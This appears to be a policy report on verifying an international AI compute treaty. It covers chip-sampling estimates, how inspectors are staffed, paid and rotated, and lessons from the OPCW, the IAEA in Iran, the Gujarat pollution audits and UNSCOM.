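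Avenhaus applies the same reasoning to public transport in Munich. If the fine is 20 times the fare, checking one passenger in 20 makes dodging cost as much on average as paying. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that the fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before checks began. An AI inspectorate would have the same problem if hosts could tell from visa applications or hotel bookings which site it would inspect next.

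False alarms weaken deterrence, because a host that might be punished anyway has less reason to comply. They also give the inspecting side a reason to stop checking when it believes the host is honest, and the host could then start to cheat. Avenhaus shows that the inspecting side can avoid this problem by announcing its plan in advance and sticking to it. A treaty could therefore publish the number of visits, the sample sizes and the rules for raising an alarm, and keep only the random selection secret.

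*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies an inspection game to a pause in AI development agreed between a leading country and one six months behind. In the main example, complying is worth 2.5 to each country, cheating without getting caught is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1.0. A country caught cheating ends up in the race, because the other country resumes development. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. Inspectors have 12 months to detect cheating, the time the trailing country would need to catch up. Four visits in that time would be enough if each had about a 9% chance of catching it.

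That figure is encouragingly low, but a country that cheats anyway still has a 68% chance of succeeding. In Gan's model, cutting that to 10% takes about six times as much monitoring. The time available also shrinks during the pause, because the number of chips keeps growing and a secret project can catch up faster. After two years it falls to 5.7 months, which leaves room for only about two quarterly visits, and each would need a 17% chance of detecting the project.

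Gan chose the values of 2.5, 3.2 and 1.0 for illustration, and no evidence exists for better ones. This lack of evidence is the main weakness of inspection games as a guide to AI. A government that expected superintelligence to bring lasting military dominance would value the gain from cheating far above any penalty another state could impose, and only near-certain detection would deter it. It seems safer to set the sample size to catch a violation that would do unacceptable harm, and to treat deterrence as an added benefit.

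### Shavit's estimate of 232 inspectors

The best-known calculation for a worldwide inspectorate is in Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In this scheme, each AI chip saves a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory at random moments, about once every ten days. Inspectors take a random sample of the world's chips, confirm each chip's serial number, read its saved fingerprints and look for signs of tampering. The owner must then show which training run produced those weights, and a single chip from a forbidden run is enough to prove a violation.

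Shavit imagined a world with 10 million AI chips, more than five times the number in 2022, each performing 3 × 10^15 operations a second. The aim was to detect any training run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end, with 90% probability. A developer would need about 1,270 chips to finish such a run in 30 days, and around 1,210 of them would have saved at least one fingerprint. With N = 10 million, r = 1,210 and b = 0.1, the sample-size formula gives about 19,000 chips a month, or about 232,000 a year, which matches Shavit's figure. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, or about four each working day, the checks take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

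In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) also roughly estimated that inspecting chips would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards inspections, or less.

The number of inspectors in Shavit's estimate depends heavily on the starting figures. Doubling the number of chips would double it. A limit of 10^24 operations would require about 2,300 inspectors, and a limit of 10^26 only 23. The guarantee also covers only runs at least twice as large as the limit, because a fingerprint saved before a run reaches the limit does not prove a violation.

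The more serious difficulty is that the scheme's main conditions are still unmet. AI chips do not yet have software that saves such fingerprints and that their owners can't disable. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) think that data-centre inspections probably can't detect forbidden training unless the chips keep some kind of activity log. The scheme also depends on packaging that reliably shows tampering, because the owner has unlimited time alone with the chip.

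Inspectors would also need a directory of who owns every AI chip in the world, and no such directory exists. Shavit acknowledged that governments might not even be able to locate many of the chips already sold. Scher and colleagues think that sites with the power of more than 100,000 H100 chips are hard to hide, but they call it a significant challenge to show that a country has no secret project using undeclared chips.

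Finally, the owner must be able to prove that its account of a training run is true without revealing the data or the code. When Shavit wrote, researchers had found ways to fool the early methods of proving this, and Shavit left finding a secure method as an open problem. There was also no reliable way to tell whether a chip was training a model or running something else, so Shavit would have exempted some chips at first. In 2025 *Verification for International AI Governance* judged that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort.

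## Hiring the inspectors and working out how many are needed

Shavit's 232 inspectors would only check sampled chips. A compute treaty would also need people to live at data centres, work inside laboratories and study what the instruments record. The parties have to decide who will employ them before hiring can begin.

### Who employs the inspectors

States can send their own officials to each other's sites, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the INF Treaty. They can also create a treaty body, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), or give the job to an existing organisation such as the IAEA.

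Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* sorts 99 verification mechanisms from past treaties by who employed the inspectors. Of the 61 mechanisms in two-party treaties, 58 (95%) used the parties' own inspectors. Of the 38 in treaties with more parties, 53% used the parties' own inspectors, 26% used a body created by the treaty and 21% used an outside body. *Who Watches?* traces the 99 mechanisms to 31 agreements, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33 treaties, but the difference doesn't affect the percentages because they are shares of mechanisms.

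These figures record what states agreed to, so they can't show which model works better. A treaty with five kinds of inspection may count five times. Two rivals may also have used their own inspectors because they trusted nobody else, whether or not those inspectors did a good job. Institutions were in charge of 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, which *Who Watches?* interprets as a sign that their credibility matters. But no state has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since it took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), so the convention is poor evidence of who would carry out such inspections well.

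The two Uppsala teams give different advice. *Who Watches?* recommends starting with two-party arrangements and preparing an international inspectorate for later. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who are considering a treaty with many members, want a new organisation modelled on the OPCW. If every member inspected every other, two states would need two inspection arrangements and 20 would need 380. A neutral body's findings are also harder to dismiss as political.

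Neither team wants to hand the work to the IAEA. The IAEA knows how to move inspectors across borders, but its staff are experts in uranium, and it answers to a board of 35 countries. The United States and China would probably not want several dozen other governments supervising checks on their most valuable companies.

For a treaty between those two countries, national inspectors seem like the better way to start. Each government would believe its own inspectors' reports and could set their pay. But other countries would have to rely on the word of two governments that might both prefer not to disclose a problem.

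The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, published in September 2026, suggests that countries without leading AI companies could help here. Australia, for example, has no such company to favour and no advanced AI programme that could use a rival's secrets. The article concedes that Beijing is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral. Another problem is that most people who have trained the largest models work in the United States or China. Still, a few observers from other countries could join the national teams from the start, and a later treaty body could hire them.

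### What a team has to know

Few people can trace an optical fibre, read a training program and question a reluctant manager in Chinese, so each team needs a mix of specialists. The table shows a possible mix for a ten-person spot-check team and a 12-person team stationed in a laboratory.

| Skill | Main use | Spot-check team | Laboratory team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Opening racks, identifying chips, reading power meters | 4 | 1 |
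| Networks | Tracing cables, examining taps and splitters | 2 | 1 |
| Machine learning | Reading code, training logs and test results | 1 | 6 |
| Security | Recognising tampering with seals, devices and logs | 1 | 2 |
| Interviewing | Questioning staff and comparing their answers | 1 | 1 |
| Treaty law | Leading the team, knowing its rights, writing the report | 1 | 1 |

All these jobs need some inspectors who speak the host's language. Two may be enough for a day of opening racks. In a laboratory, most of the team should speak it, because software can translate documents, but relying on it in conversation makes it hard to notice when an engineer is avoiding a question.

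The OPCW trains its specialists in each other's work, and a compute inspectorate could do the same. In the year to mid-2025, 11 new OPCW inspectors completed their first training. Others practised interviewing through role play, 18 took a course in diplomatic negotiation, and 13 trained with live chemical agents in Slovakia. For AI inspectors, the equivalent of live-agent training would be a hall of real server racks in which instructors have swapped a few chips and rerouted a cable.

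### Competing with AI companies for staff

Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior machine learning engineers at the leading AI developers at $500,000 to $3 million. On these figures, even the lowest-paid of these engineers earn almost four times as much as the best-paid inspectors.

The inspectors' range is consistent with the official pay for a more senior post. In 2026 the OPCW advertised for a director to run its verification division, several grades above an inspector. The notice, OPCW's *Director, Verification (D-2) (Re-opened)*, estimates the pay at $15,952 a month, or about $191,000 a year, depending on family status and a location adjustment. That is less than 40% of the lowest figure for the engineers, though pay at international organisations is usually free of national income tax, which narrows the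 gap a little.

The pay gap matters mainly for the machine learning posts. Data-centre technicians, interpreters and most network engineers don't earn $500,000, and they could do much of the work at the racks. Some machine learning engineers might take a pay cut because they believe in the work. Many employees of leading AI companies signed July's open letter on pacing, but giving up a few million dollars is a much bigger sacrifice than signing a letter.

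Secondment would avoid the pay problem, because a company or government would lend an engineer and keep paying the salary. It is also quick, and the engineer's knowledge is up to date. But the engineer would expect to return to an employer with an interest in the findings, and might bring back a competitor's methods. Seconded engineers are therefore better suited to designing instruments and training inspectors than to working inside a rival's laboratory.

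Fixed terms make the job easier to accept, since an engineer may give up high pay for three years but not for thirty. They also bring in people who know the latest hardware. But inspectors leave soon after they have learned what normal activity looks like at their sites.

Rules on later employment, such as the ban the Oxford report suggested for assessors, protect the host's secrets. Few engineers would accept a ban of several years without compensation. If an inspector served for five years and then received $250,000 a year during a two-year ban, the ban would add $100,000 to the cost of each year of service. The inspector's home country would also have to enforce the ban, and it might do so weakly if it wanted the secrets.

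Hiring contractors, as at Votkinsk, is another way to pay more than a government's salary scale allows. For the machine learning posts, the most promising combination seems to be a five-year term at near-market pay, followed by a paid ban. The other posts could pay ordinary public salaries.

### The seven-year limit at the OPCW

The OPCW calls itself a "non-career organisation" and normally limits its professional staff to seven years of service. The OPCW's *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (2023) notes that the limit applies to nearly all of them, including inspectors, but not to language staff or general support staff.

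The limit makes it difficult to keep the right mix of specialists. It also interferes with training new inspectors and with succession planning, according to the OPCW's 2025 update on readiness. The loss is most serious for skills that people can no longer learn on the job. The last declared chemical weapons stockpiles were destroyed in July 2023, so without exemptions, everyone who watched the destruction as an OPCW inspector will have left by July 2030. Yet in its *Medium-Term Plan of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2025), the OPCW expects a large operation in Syria, which has still not declared its whole chemical weapons programme.

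Member states have gradually loosened the rule. The OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2017) already made an exception for former inspectors. In November 2023, the OPCW (2023) allowed the director-general to extend up to ten contracts by a year at a time, for at most three years. Some states blocked a wider right to rehire former staff because they feared it would further disadvantage regions already underrepresented in the organisation.

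In March 2025, the OPCW's member states agreed that former staff may fill up to 20 posts for one more seven-year term, normally after at least three years away (OPCW, 2025). The states will review the arrangement in 2027. By July 2025, the OPCW reported that rehiring inspectors had had a "noticeable positive impact" on its work, though it gave no measurements.

A three-year break would be worse for an AI inspector than for a chemist, because AI hardware and training methods might change completely in that time. A compute inspectorate could instead limit how long inspectors stay at one site, which also helps guard against bias, and let good inspectors remain in the organisation. If it copied the seven-year limit, it would have to replace at least one person in seven every year.

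### When the host rejects an inspector

A state may refuse individual IAEA inspectors, or accept them and later withdraw its acceptance. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors who specialized in uranium enrichment. Grossi (2023), the head of the IAEA, protested in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* that Iran had removed about a third of the most experienced inspectors assigned to it, but he conceded that the safeguards agreement formally permitted this.

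Dawn's *IAEA condemns Iran's barring of inspectors* (2023) cited a diplomat in Vienna who said that Iran had rejected all the French and German members of the IAEA's inspection team, which already had no Americans or Britons. The IAEA's board took no action that November, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*. In June 2024 the board called on Iran to reverse the decision, as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records.

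A long list of accepted inspectors helps little if the host can remove the people who understand the most sensitive equipment. Iran never ran short of accepted inspectors, and still had 122 on its list in September 2025, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). But if the core group had shared its work equally, losing a third of its members would have left each of the rest with 50% more work.

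By then even inspectors Iran had accepted could do little. Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety, and Iran had passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the IAEA signed a new agreement in Cairo that September, and the IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by 19 November. On 20 November the agency's board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026), and Iran ended the agreement the same day.

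The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. In November Iran refused to discuss new inspections while the American president was threatening further strikes (Naharnet, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, and that Iran's highly enriched uranium remained unaccounted for.

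Better rules about accepting inspectors might have prevented the loss of inspectors in 2023, though no such rule could have survived a war. A compute treaty could let the host reject up to a tenth of the listed inspectors each year without giving reasons. An inspector already at work would stay until the host had accepted a replacement with the same speciality, except in cases of misconduct. The inspecting side should also list more specialists than it needs, perhaps three for every two posts.

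If a treaty body hired the inspectors, the United States might reject every Chinese inspector and China every American one, which would exclude many of the people who know most about large AI systems. National teams avoid this problem because each host knows that all the inspectors will come from the rival country.

A host can also obstruct inspectors by delaying their visas. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to give inspectors visas valid for at least two years. By May 2025, 75% of the 193 members had issued or promised such visas, or did not require one. Another 15% gave visas for a year or less, and 10% had not answered or had sent incomplete information. A compute treaty could avoid such gaps by counting an inspector's acceptance onto the list as a visa.

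Finally, the inspectorate needs money to keep its teams together when a host shuts them out. The IAEA has had no access to Iran's bombed sites for 17 months, which is a fifth of the time an inspector could serve under a seven-year limit.

### A headcount for 20 large sites

Suppose a treaty covers 20 data centres the size of the example site, 200 smaller sites without resident inspectors, and ten AI laboratories. Each employee works about 1,700 hours a year after holidays, illness and training.

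A year has 8,760 hours and one person works 1,700 of them, so staffing one post around the clock takes about 5.15 people. Staffing two such posts at each of the 20 large sites takes 206 people.

Those two people cannot watch the gates and attend repairs at the same time. The example site has about 14 repairs a day. If each one occupies two inspectors for half an hour, repairs add 14 hours of work a day, which requires three more people per site.

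The baseline inspection is a large job, but most of it happens only once. The earlier figure of four weeks for ten pairs was based on an hour per rack. With a scanner for the serial numbers, a pair might need only 30 minutes per rack, or 700 pair-hours for a site with 1,400 racks. Ten pairs could then finish a site in two weeks and all 20 sites in 40 weeks. They could spend the next year on the smaller sites, and after that recheck sites that the host had enlarged or rebuilt. At an hour per rack, the same schedule would need 20 pairs.

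If the treaty set the number of yearly spot checks at 20% of the number of smaller sites, there would be 40 a year. Each visit might take ten inspectors 70 hours apiece, including preparation, travel and report writing. That adds up to 28,000 hours a year, or about 17 full-time inspectors, which in practice means two teams of ten.

A laboratory with the computing power of the example site could run up to 86 jobs a day above 10^23 operations. If inspectors spend eight hours on each of five jobs and ten minutes on each of the rest, the work takes 53.5 hours a day, which requires about 12 inspectors per laboratory.

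Analysts would investigate alarms from the instruments. If the instruments wrongly flag 1% of racks each week, the 20 large sites would produce 280 false alarms weekly. Investigating each one for four hours would take 34 analysts. Another 30 people could study satellite images, electricity data and chip sales for signs of undeclared sites, but the figure of 30 is a guess.

| Group | People |
|---|---|
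| Resident inspectors, two posts at each of 20 sites | 206 |
| Inspectors attending repairs | 60 |
| Baseline team | 20 |
| Spot-check teams | 20 |
| Laboratory teams | 120 |
| Analysts | 64 |
| New recruits in training | 35 |
| Managers, lawyers, interpreters and other support staff | 131 |
| **Total** | **656** |

The number in training is based on the assumption that a seventh of the 490 inspectors and analysts leave each year and that each replacement trains for six months. The size of the last group is based on an assumed ratio of one support worker for every four other people. If the United States and China each ran their own inspectorate, they would divide the field posts between them but duplicate some analysts and managers.

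The total depends most on the number of large sites. Each one adds about 15 people, so a treaty covering 100 of them instead of 20 would need about 1,200 more, not counting trainees and support staff. Two posts per site may also be too few. Votkinsk had four people on duty in every shift, and the same staffing at 20 data centres would add another 206. The parties could need fewer inspectors if they moved their chips into fewer, larger buildings and replaced some posts with cameras and sensors once these had proved reliable.

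### Comparing the cost with existing inspectorates

At $250,000 a person for pay, travel and housing, 656 people would cost $164 million a year. About 96 of them would be machine learning specialists: 60 in the laboratories, two in the spot-check teams and the 34 analysts who look into alarms. Paying each specialist $500,000 instead of $130,000 would add $36 million, bringing the total to about $200 million. Paying them $3 million each would instead add $276 million, more than the cost of the rest of the inspectorate. These figures exclude the monitoring equipment.

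The inspectors would cost little compared with the hardware. The 20 large sites would hold about two million chips, worth $60 billion at $30,000 each. If the chips last five years, they depreciate by $12 billion a year, and the inspectors would cost less than 2% of that.

The On-Site Inspection Agency planned to spend about $230 million in today's money on its first year of INF inspections, 1988, slightly more than this imaginary inspectorate would cost. The OPCW is much smaller. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say it has about 100 inspectors, and the encyclopedia article *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* gives its total 2020 budget as €71 million. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 106th Session* (2024) set a target of 200 inspections of chemical plants that year.

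The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021, and in 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. But its inspectors rarely stay long. Nuclear Engineering International reported that they spent just over 14,000 days in the field in 2023. Staffing two posts around the clock at each of 20 data centres would take 43,800 eight-hour shifts a year, about three times that number. The IAEA can manage with fewer people because it relies heavily on seals and cameras to monitor sites between visits.

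Intensive monitoring is also expensive for the IAEA. It estimated that the extra checks Iran accepted under its 2015 nuclear deal and a related protocol cost €10.4 million a year, although Iran stopped allowing most of them in 2021. The same amount would pay for the resident inspectors and repair teams at three of the example data centres.

Recruiting inspectors would probably be harder than funding them. The inspectorate would need nearly 500 inspectors and analysts at the start and 70 new ones every year, while the OPCW trained 11 new inspectors in its latest reporting year. IFP cites a count of barely 50 people worldwide who work on technical AI verification. The United States had its first team at Votkinsk less than seven months after signing the INF Treaty, but that team had 30 people and used skills that the armed forces and their contractors already had. Governments could recruit the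 first 50 or 100 inspectors for a compute treaty before signing it and put them to work on the joint tests, which need the same skills.

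## Checking the inspectors

An inspectorate with nearly 500 inspectors and analysts will employ some careless people and perhaps a few dishonest ones, so it needs a way to find out which reports it can trust. For example, a spot-check team may report that it opened 40 racks and that they all matched the host's declaration. The report would look the same if the team had skipped the last ten to catch a flight.

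| Failure | Example | What could reveal it | What guards against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | After thousands of honest repairs, a pair stops reading serial numbers | Planted errors; a second inspection | Varied work; moves between sites |
| Sympathy | A resident inspector accepts excuses from technicians who have become friends | More findings when a new team takes over | Limits on time at one site; changes of partner |
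| Bribe or future job | An inspector passes an altered rack | A second inspection; unexplained money | Random assignment; a paid ban on later jobs |
| Pressure | A team leader drops a finding just before a summit | Notes that differ from the final report | Separate written statements; a right to dissent |
| Spying | A technician hides a receiver in a camera cabinet | Unexplained radio signals; the host's own examination | Permanent staff; two people at every maintenance job |

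Good pay does little to prevent bribery by a state. The 1,008 chips in 14 racks cost about $30 million. A host that wanted an inspector to overlook them could offer ten years' pay, at $250,000 a year, for less than a tenth of that. Keeping the host from knowing which inspector will come, or whether another will follow, is more useful because it makes bribes unreliable.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

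The best experimental evidence on honest inspection comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited three times a year, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor. The regulator could revoke the licences of dishonest auditors, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. Even so, plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while an honest one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

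Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test new auditing rules over two years. They randomly put 233 plants under the new rules and left 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks, repeating a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

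Near the end, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but only 41% of the back-checks did. A suspicious 73% of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%.

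Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied. This suggests that the difference came from the rules and not from better auditors.

The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants got all four together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, but this is weaker evidence because all the auditors under the new rules became eligible for the bonus at once. Some false reporting continued. Duflo and colleagues add that the results might fade over time, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

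The plants responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of this difference, and capping their readings shrinks it by between a third and a half. Accurate reports changed a plant's behaviour mainly where a serious penalty was likely to follow. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was only slightly too high.

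In 2015 the regulator extended the reforms across the state, using software that assigns auditors at random.

### What carries over to a treaty

Under a compute treaty, no host would hire its own inspectors, which would avoid the worst feature of the old system. But a host that may reject inspectors can get a similar result by rejecting the most capable ones. Limiting rejections would help, and so would drawing each team at random from the accepted list shortly before it travels. Because there are so few specialists, the inspectorate would have to draw separately for each skill.

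Back-checks, in which a second team repeats an inspection, would carry over well to compute sites. The imaginary inspectorate makes 40 spot checks a year at smaller sites, and repeating eight of them would take about three more full-time inspectors. If each report has a 20% chance of a back-check, an inspector who falsifies five reports has a 67% chance of having at least one of them checked. The host might undo changes to a rack before the second team arrives, so the first team should seal every rack it has checked. If the seal is intact, the second team will find any changes that the first team should have found.

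To check resident inspectors, analysts elsewhere could watch recordings of randomly chosen repairs. If each review took half an hour, one or two people in total could review 5% of the roughly 5,100 chip replacements a year at each of the 20 large sites.

The accuracy bonus is harder to copy. Two inspectors who count the chips in a rack should get the same number, but they may honestly disagree about whether a training run was meant to make a model more capable. A bonus for agreement would encourage each to guess what the other will write. Paying them for each violation they find would be worse, since it would reward false alarms.

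Gujarat's auditors mostly had a reason to be too lenient. National inspectors might face pressure to be too harsh or too lenient, because their own government might want a violation as an excuse to leave the treaty, or might want to ignore one to save a negotiation. Back-checkers from the same government would face the same pressure. Observers from other countries could do some of the back-checks, but they would need the host's consent.

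Gujarat also had a regulator with power over both the plants and the auditors, whereas the United States and China would have no authority above them. Each government can still use back-checks to learn how far to trust its own inspectors, but the governments would have to share the results to persuade anyone else.

### Experience and familiarity

Companies send auditors to check whether their suppliers follow a code of conduct. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2021) describes an analysis of nearly 17,000 such audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Audits found fewer violations when the team had visited the supplier before, had less training or experience, or was all male, and when the supplier paid for the audit. Unlike the Gujarat study, this was not an experiment, so differences between suppliers may explain some of the pattern. The payment result does agree with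 Gujarat's.

Experience therefore seems to make auditors stricter, while familiarity with a particular site seems to make them more lenient. This supports limiting how long inspectors stay at one site, but not how long they stay in the organisation.

Moving people is not enough if the whole organisation is too deferential. In 2009 William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study what had gone wrong before the financial crisis. PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) quotes the resulting report, which found that a number of people thought supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks" and so had been less aggressive in finding problems and following them up. One supervisor told the reviewers, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in," meaning that the banks were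 in effect controlling their regulators.

This is one person's impression, and the review collected opinions without measuring how many problems the supervisors missed. But if capture can happen in three weeks, limiting supervisors to several years at one bank will not prevent it. New supervisors were presumably learning from colleagues and managers how hard they were expected to push the bank.

Senior officials asked Beim to remove the remark from the report, but he refused. According to CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014), the report came to public attention through a lawsuit by a former employee, Carmen Segarra, who said the Fed had fired her for following its recommendations. An inspectorate that commissions an outside review should agree in advance who will receive it, because the managers may be part of the problem.

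### How long should an inspector stay?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has changed its limit on how long an inspector may stay at one plant several times. Its *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (1997) recounts the early history. The resident inspector programme began in 1978 with a limit of three years, to keep inspectors objective. The NRC raised the limit to five years in 1981, when moving house had become so expensive that inspectors were leaving.

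In 1983 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, objected to compulsory moves. It said inspectors needed one to two years to get to know a plant, and that forcing them to move would drive out experienced people. The NRC dropped the limit in 1984 but returned to a five-year limit in 1988. In the late 1990s it began extending this to seven years, partly to save money. In September 2025 it raised the limit to ten years because it was still struggling to fill the posts, according to NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025).

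If an inspector needs 18 months to learn a plant, a three-year posting leaves half the time for fully competent work. Five years leaves 70%, seven years 79% and ten years 85%. The latest extension therefore adds little expertise and mainly helps recruitment.

The NRC has less evidence on objectivity. In 1997 its staff wrote that the five-year rule seemed to have helped, but their paper gave figures only for experience and departures. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) listed an investigation into inconsistent guidance on inspectors' postings and objectivity.

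Resident inspectors must also spend at least a week each year inspecting another site, according to NRC (2026). This seems an easy way to remind them how other sites normally operate. In 2025 the NRC gave its measure of "objectivity through diverse experience" a red rating, the worst possible, which its staff blamed on that year's government shutdown (*NRC's Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, 2026).

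Data centres resemble one another more than nuclear plants do, so an AI inspector might learn a new site in three months. An inspector posted for one to two years would then be fully competent for 75% to 88% of that time. Inspectors should leave at different times so that a new arrival can learn from someone who knows the site, although the newcomer may also pick up that person's bad habits.

### How intelligence agencies used UNSCOM

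After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to confirm that Iraq had destroyed its missiles and its chemical and biological weapons. Iraq hid material from the inspectors, and UNSCOM had no intelligence service, so it asked governments for help. According to TIME's *Bugging Saddam* (1999), the United States lent UNSCOM a spy plane, and inspectors later carried radio scanners in backpacks to listen to the Iraqi units that were moving weapons. In March 1998 American agents entered Iraq as UNSCOM staff and installed hidden automatic listening devices.

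UNSCOM's leaders knew about this operation. But the units that hid the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, so the recordings were useful for more than disarmament. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* notes that the United States gave UNSCOM the parts of the recordings relevant to its work and kept the rest.

*U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman, 1999) describes a second operation, which UNSCOM's two successive chairmen did not know about. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites. Inspectors at first drove out to collect the tapes, but in March 1996 UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. The American technicians who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas in the stations to intercept the Iraqi army's ordinary communications, which had little to do with banned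 weapons. The CIA told UNSCOM's American deputy chairman about the operation so that headquarters staff would not interfere.

Several people noticed that something was wrong. UNSCOM's technical staff detected short bursts of radio signals when American spy planes flew over, but couldn't find the source. Its director of operations, an American colonel, clashed with the relays' chief designer, who disclosed very little about the work. Washington eventually recalled the colonel. An Iranian agent in Baghdad suspected an American listening operation and reported it to Tehran. Britain intercepted the message and asked the United States for an explanation in May 1997, but did not get one.

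American newspapers revealed the first operation in January 1999 and the second that March. Gellman relied on documents and unnamed officials for the second, and the US government would neither confirm nor deny it. Rolf Ekeus, who had led UNSCOM until 1997, found the story hard to believe, because Iraqi technicians were always taking the relays apart and should have noticed the antennas.

Iraq had already stopped the inspections in August 1998, but the revelations made it harder to restart them. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, already facing criticism in the Security Council, announced in February 1999 that he would not seek another term. In March a UN panel called for monitoring to resume, with UN employees replacing experts on loan from governments wherever possible (*Springer, UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*). That December the Security Council created a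 new body to replace UNSCOM, with France, Russia and China abstaining (Washington Institute).

Inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002. In the meantime, Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* (2000) reported that even the CIA found it difficult to assess Iraq's weapons programmes without people on the ground. The United States had learned about Iraqi troop movements, but in doing so it had risked losing much better information about the weapons it was worried about.

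In a treaty between two countries, each host would assume that the other country's inspectors report to their own government, so spying would betray less trust. But technicians who maintain instruments would have the same opportunity to spy as those in Iraq had. Engineers on loan should therefore not install or repair instruments without someone from another employer present. A treaty body should also employ enough technical staff to understand what the engineers on loan are doing, and governments should not be able to recall an official who asks awkward questions.

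The host can spy on the inspectors too. UN officials suspected that Iraq was learning about UNSCOM's movements from Iraqi officials assigned to the UN, according to a press report reproduced by Global Policy Forum. An inspectorate can limit this by telling as few people as possible which site it has drawn for inspection.

### Pairs, separate reports and planted errors

If 2% of inspectors would accept a bribe and partners acted independently, both members of a pair would accept one only 0.04% of the time. Partners who have worked together for months are not independent, so inspectors should change partners often. Pairing inspectors of different nationalities also makes spying harder, because a government's agent would have to work in front of someone with no reason to help. Pairs do less to prevent routine mistakes, since each partner may assume that the other has read the serial number.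 Partners should record their readings separately and compare them afterwards.

Separate reports would also protect inspectors from pressure. Each inspector would write down the main findings before the team discusses them, and would send a copy to an office outside the team leader's control. Anyone who wanted to remove a finding would then have to alter several records. The joint report that both countries sign could still use milder language, as long as the inspectorate keeps the originals.

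Inspectors who disagree with their managers also need a way to have the dispute reviewed. The NRC has a formal procedure for this, called a Differing Professional Opinion, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) advises it to resolve such cases faster. Speed would matter even more for AI, because a forbidden training run could finish before a months-long dispute about it was resolved.

Rotating inspectors helps keep them from growing sympathetic to their hosts or falling into routine, but it can make spying easier, because every new arrival gives an intelligence service another chance to place an agent. Rotation also can't show whether the inspectors are doing their job.

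Headquarters can use planted errors to test whether inspectors are paying attention. It could change one digit of a serial number in the list that inspectors carry, so that a properly declared chip appears to be undeclared. Attentive inspectors will report the mismatch. The test requires nothing from the host. If a team passed 29 tests in a row, which would take 29 weeks at one test a week, headquarters could be 95% confident that the team catches more than 90% of these errors. Headquarters would have to explain each test before the report reaches the host as an accusation.

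Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical case for having an employer secretly change something to see whether the monitor reports it. They considered back-checks a good substitute in Gujarat because pollution varies on its own. But at an honest data centre nearly every rack will match its declaration, so without planted errors inspectors would rarely have anything to find.

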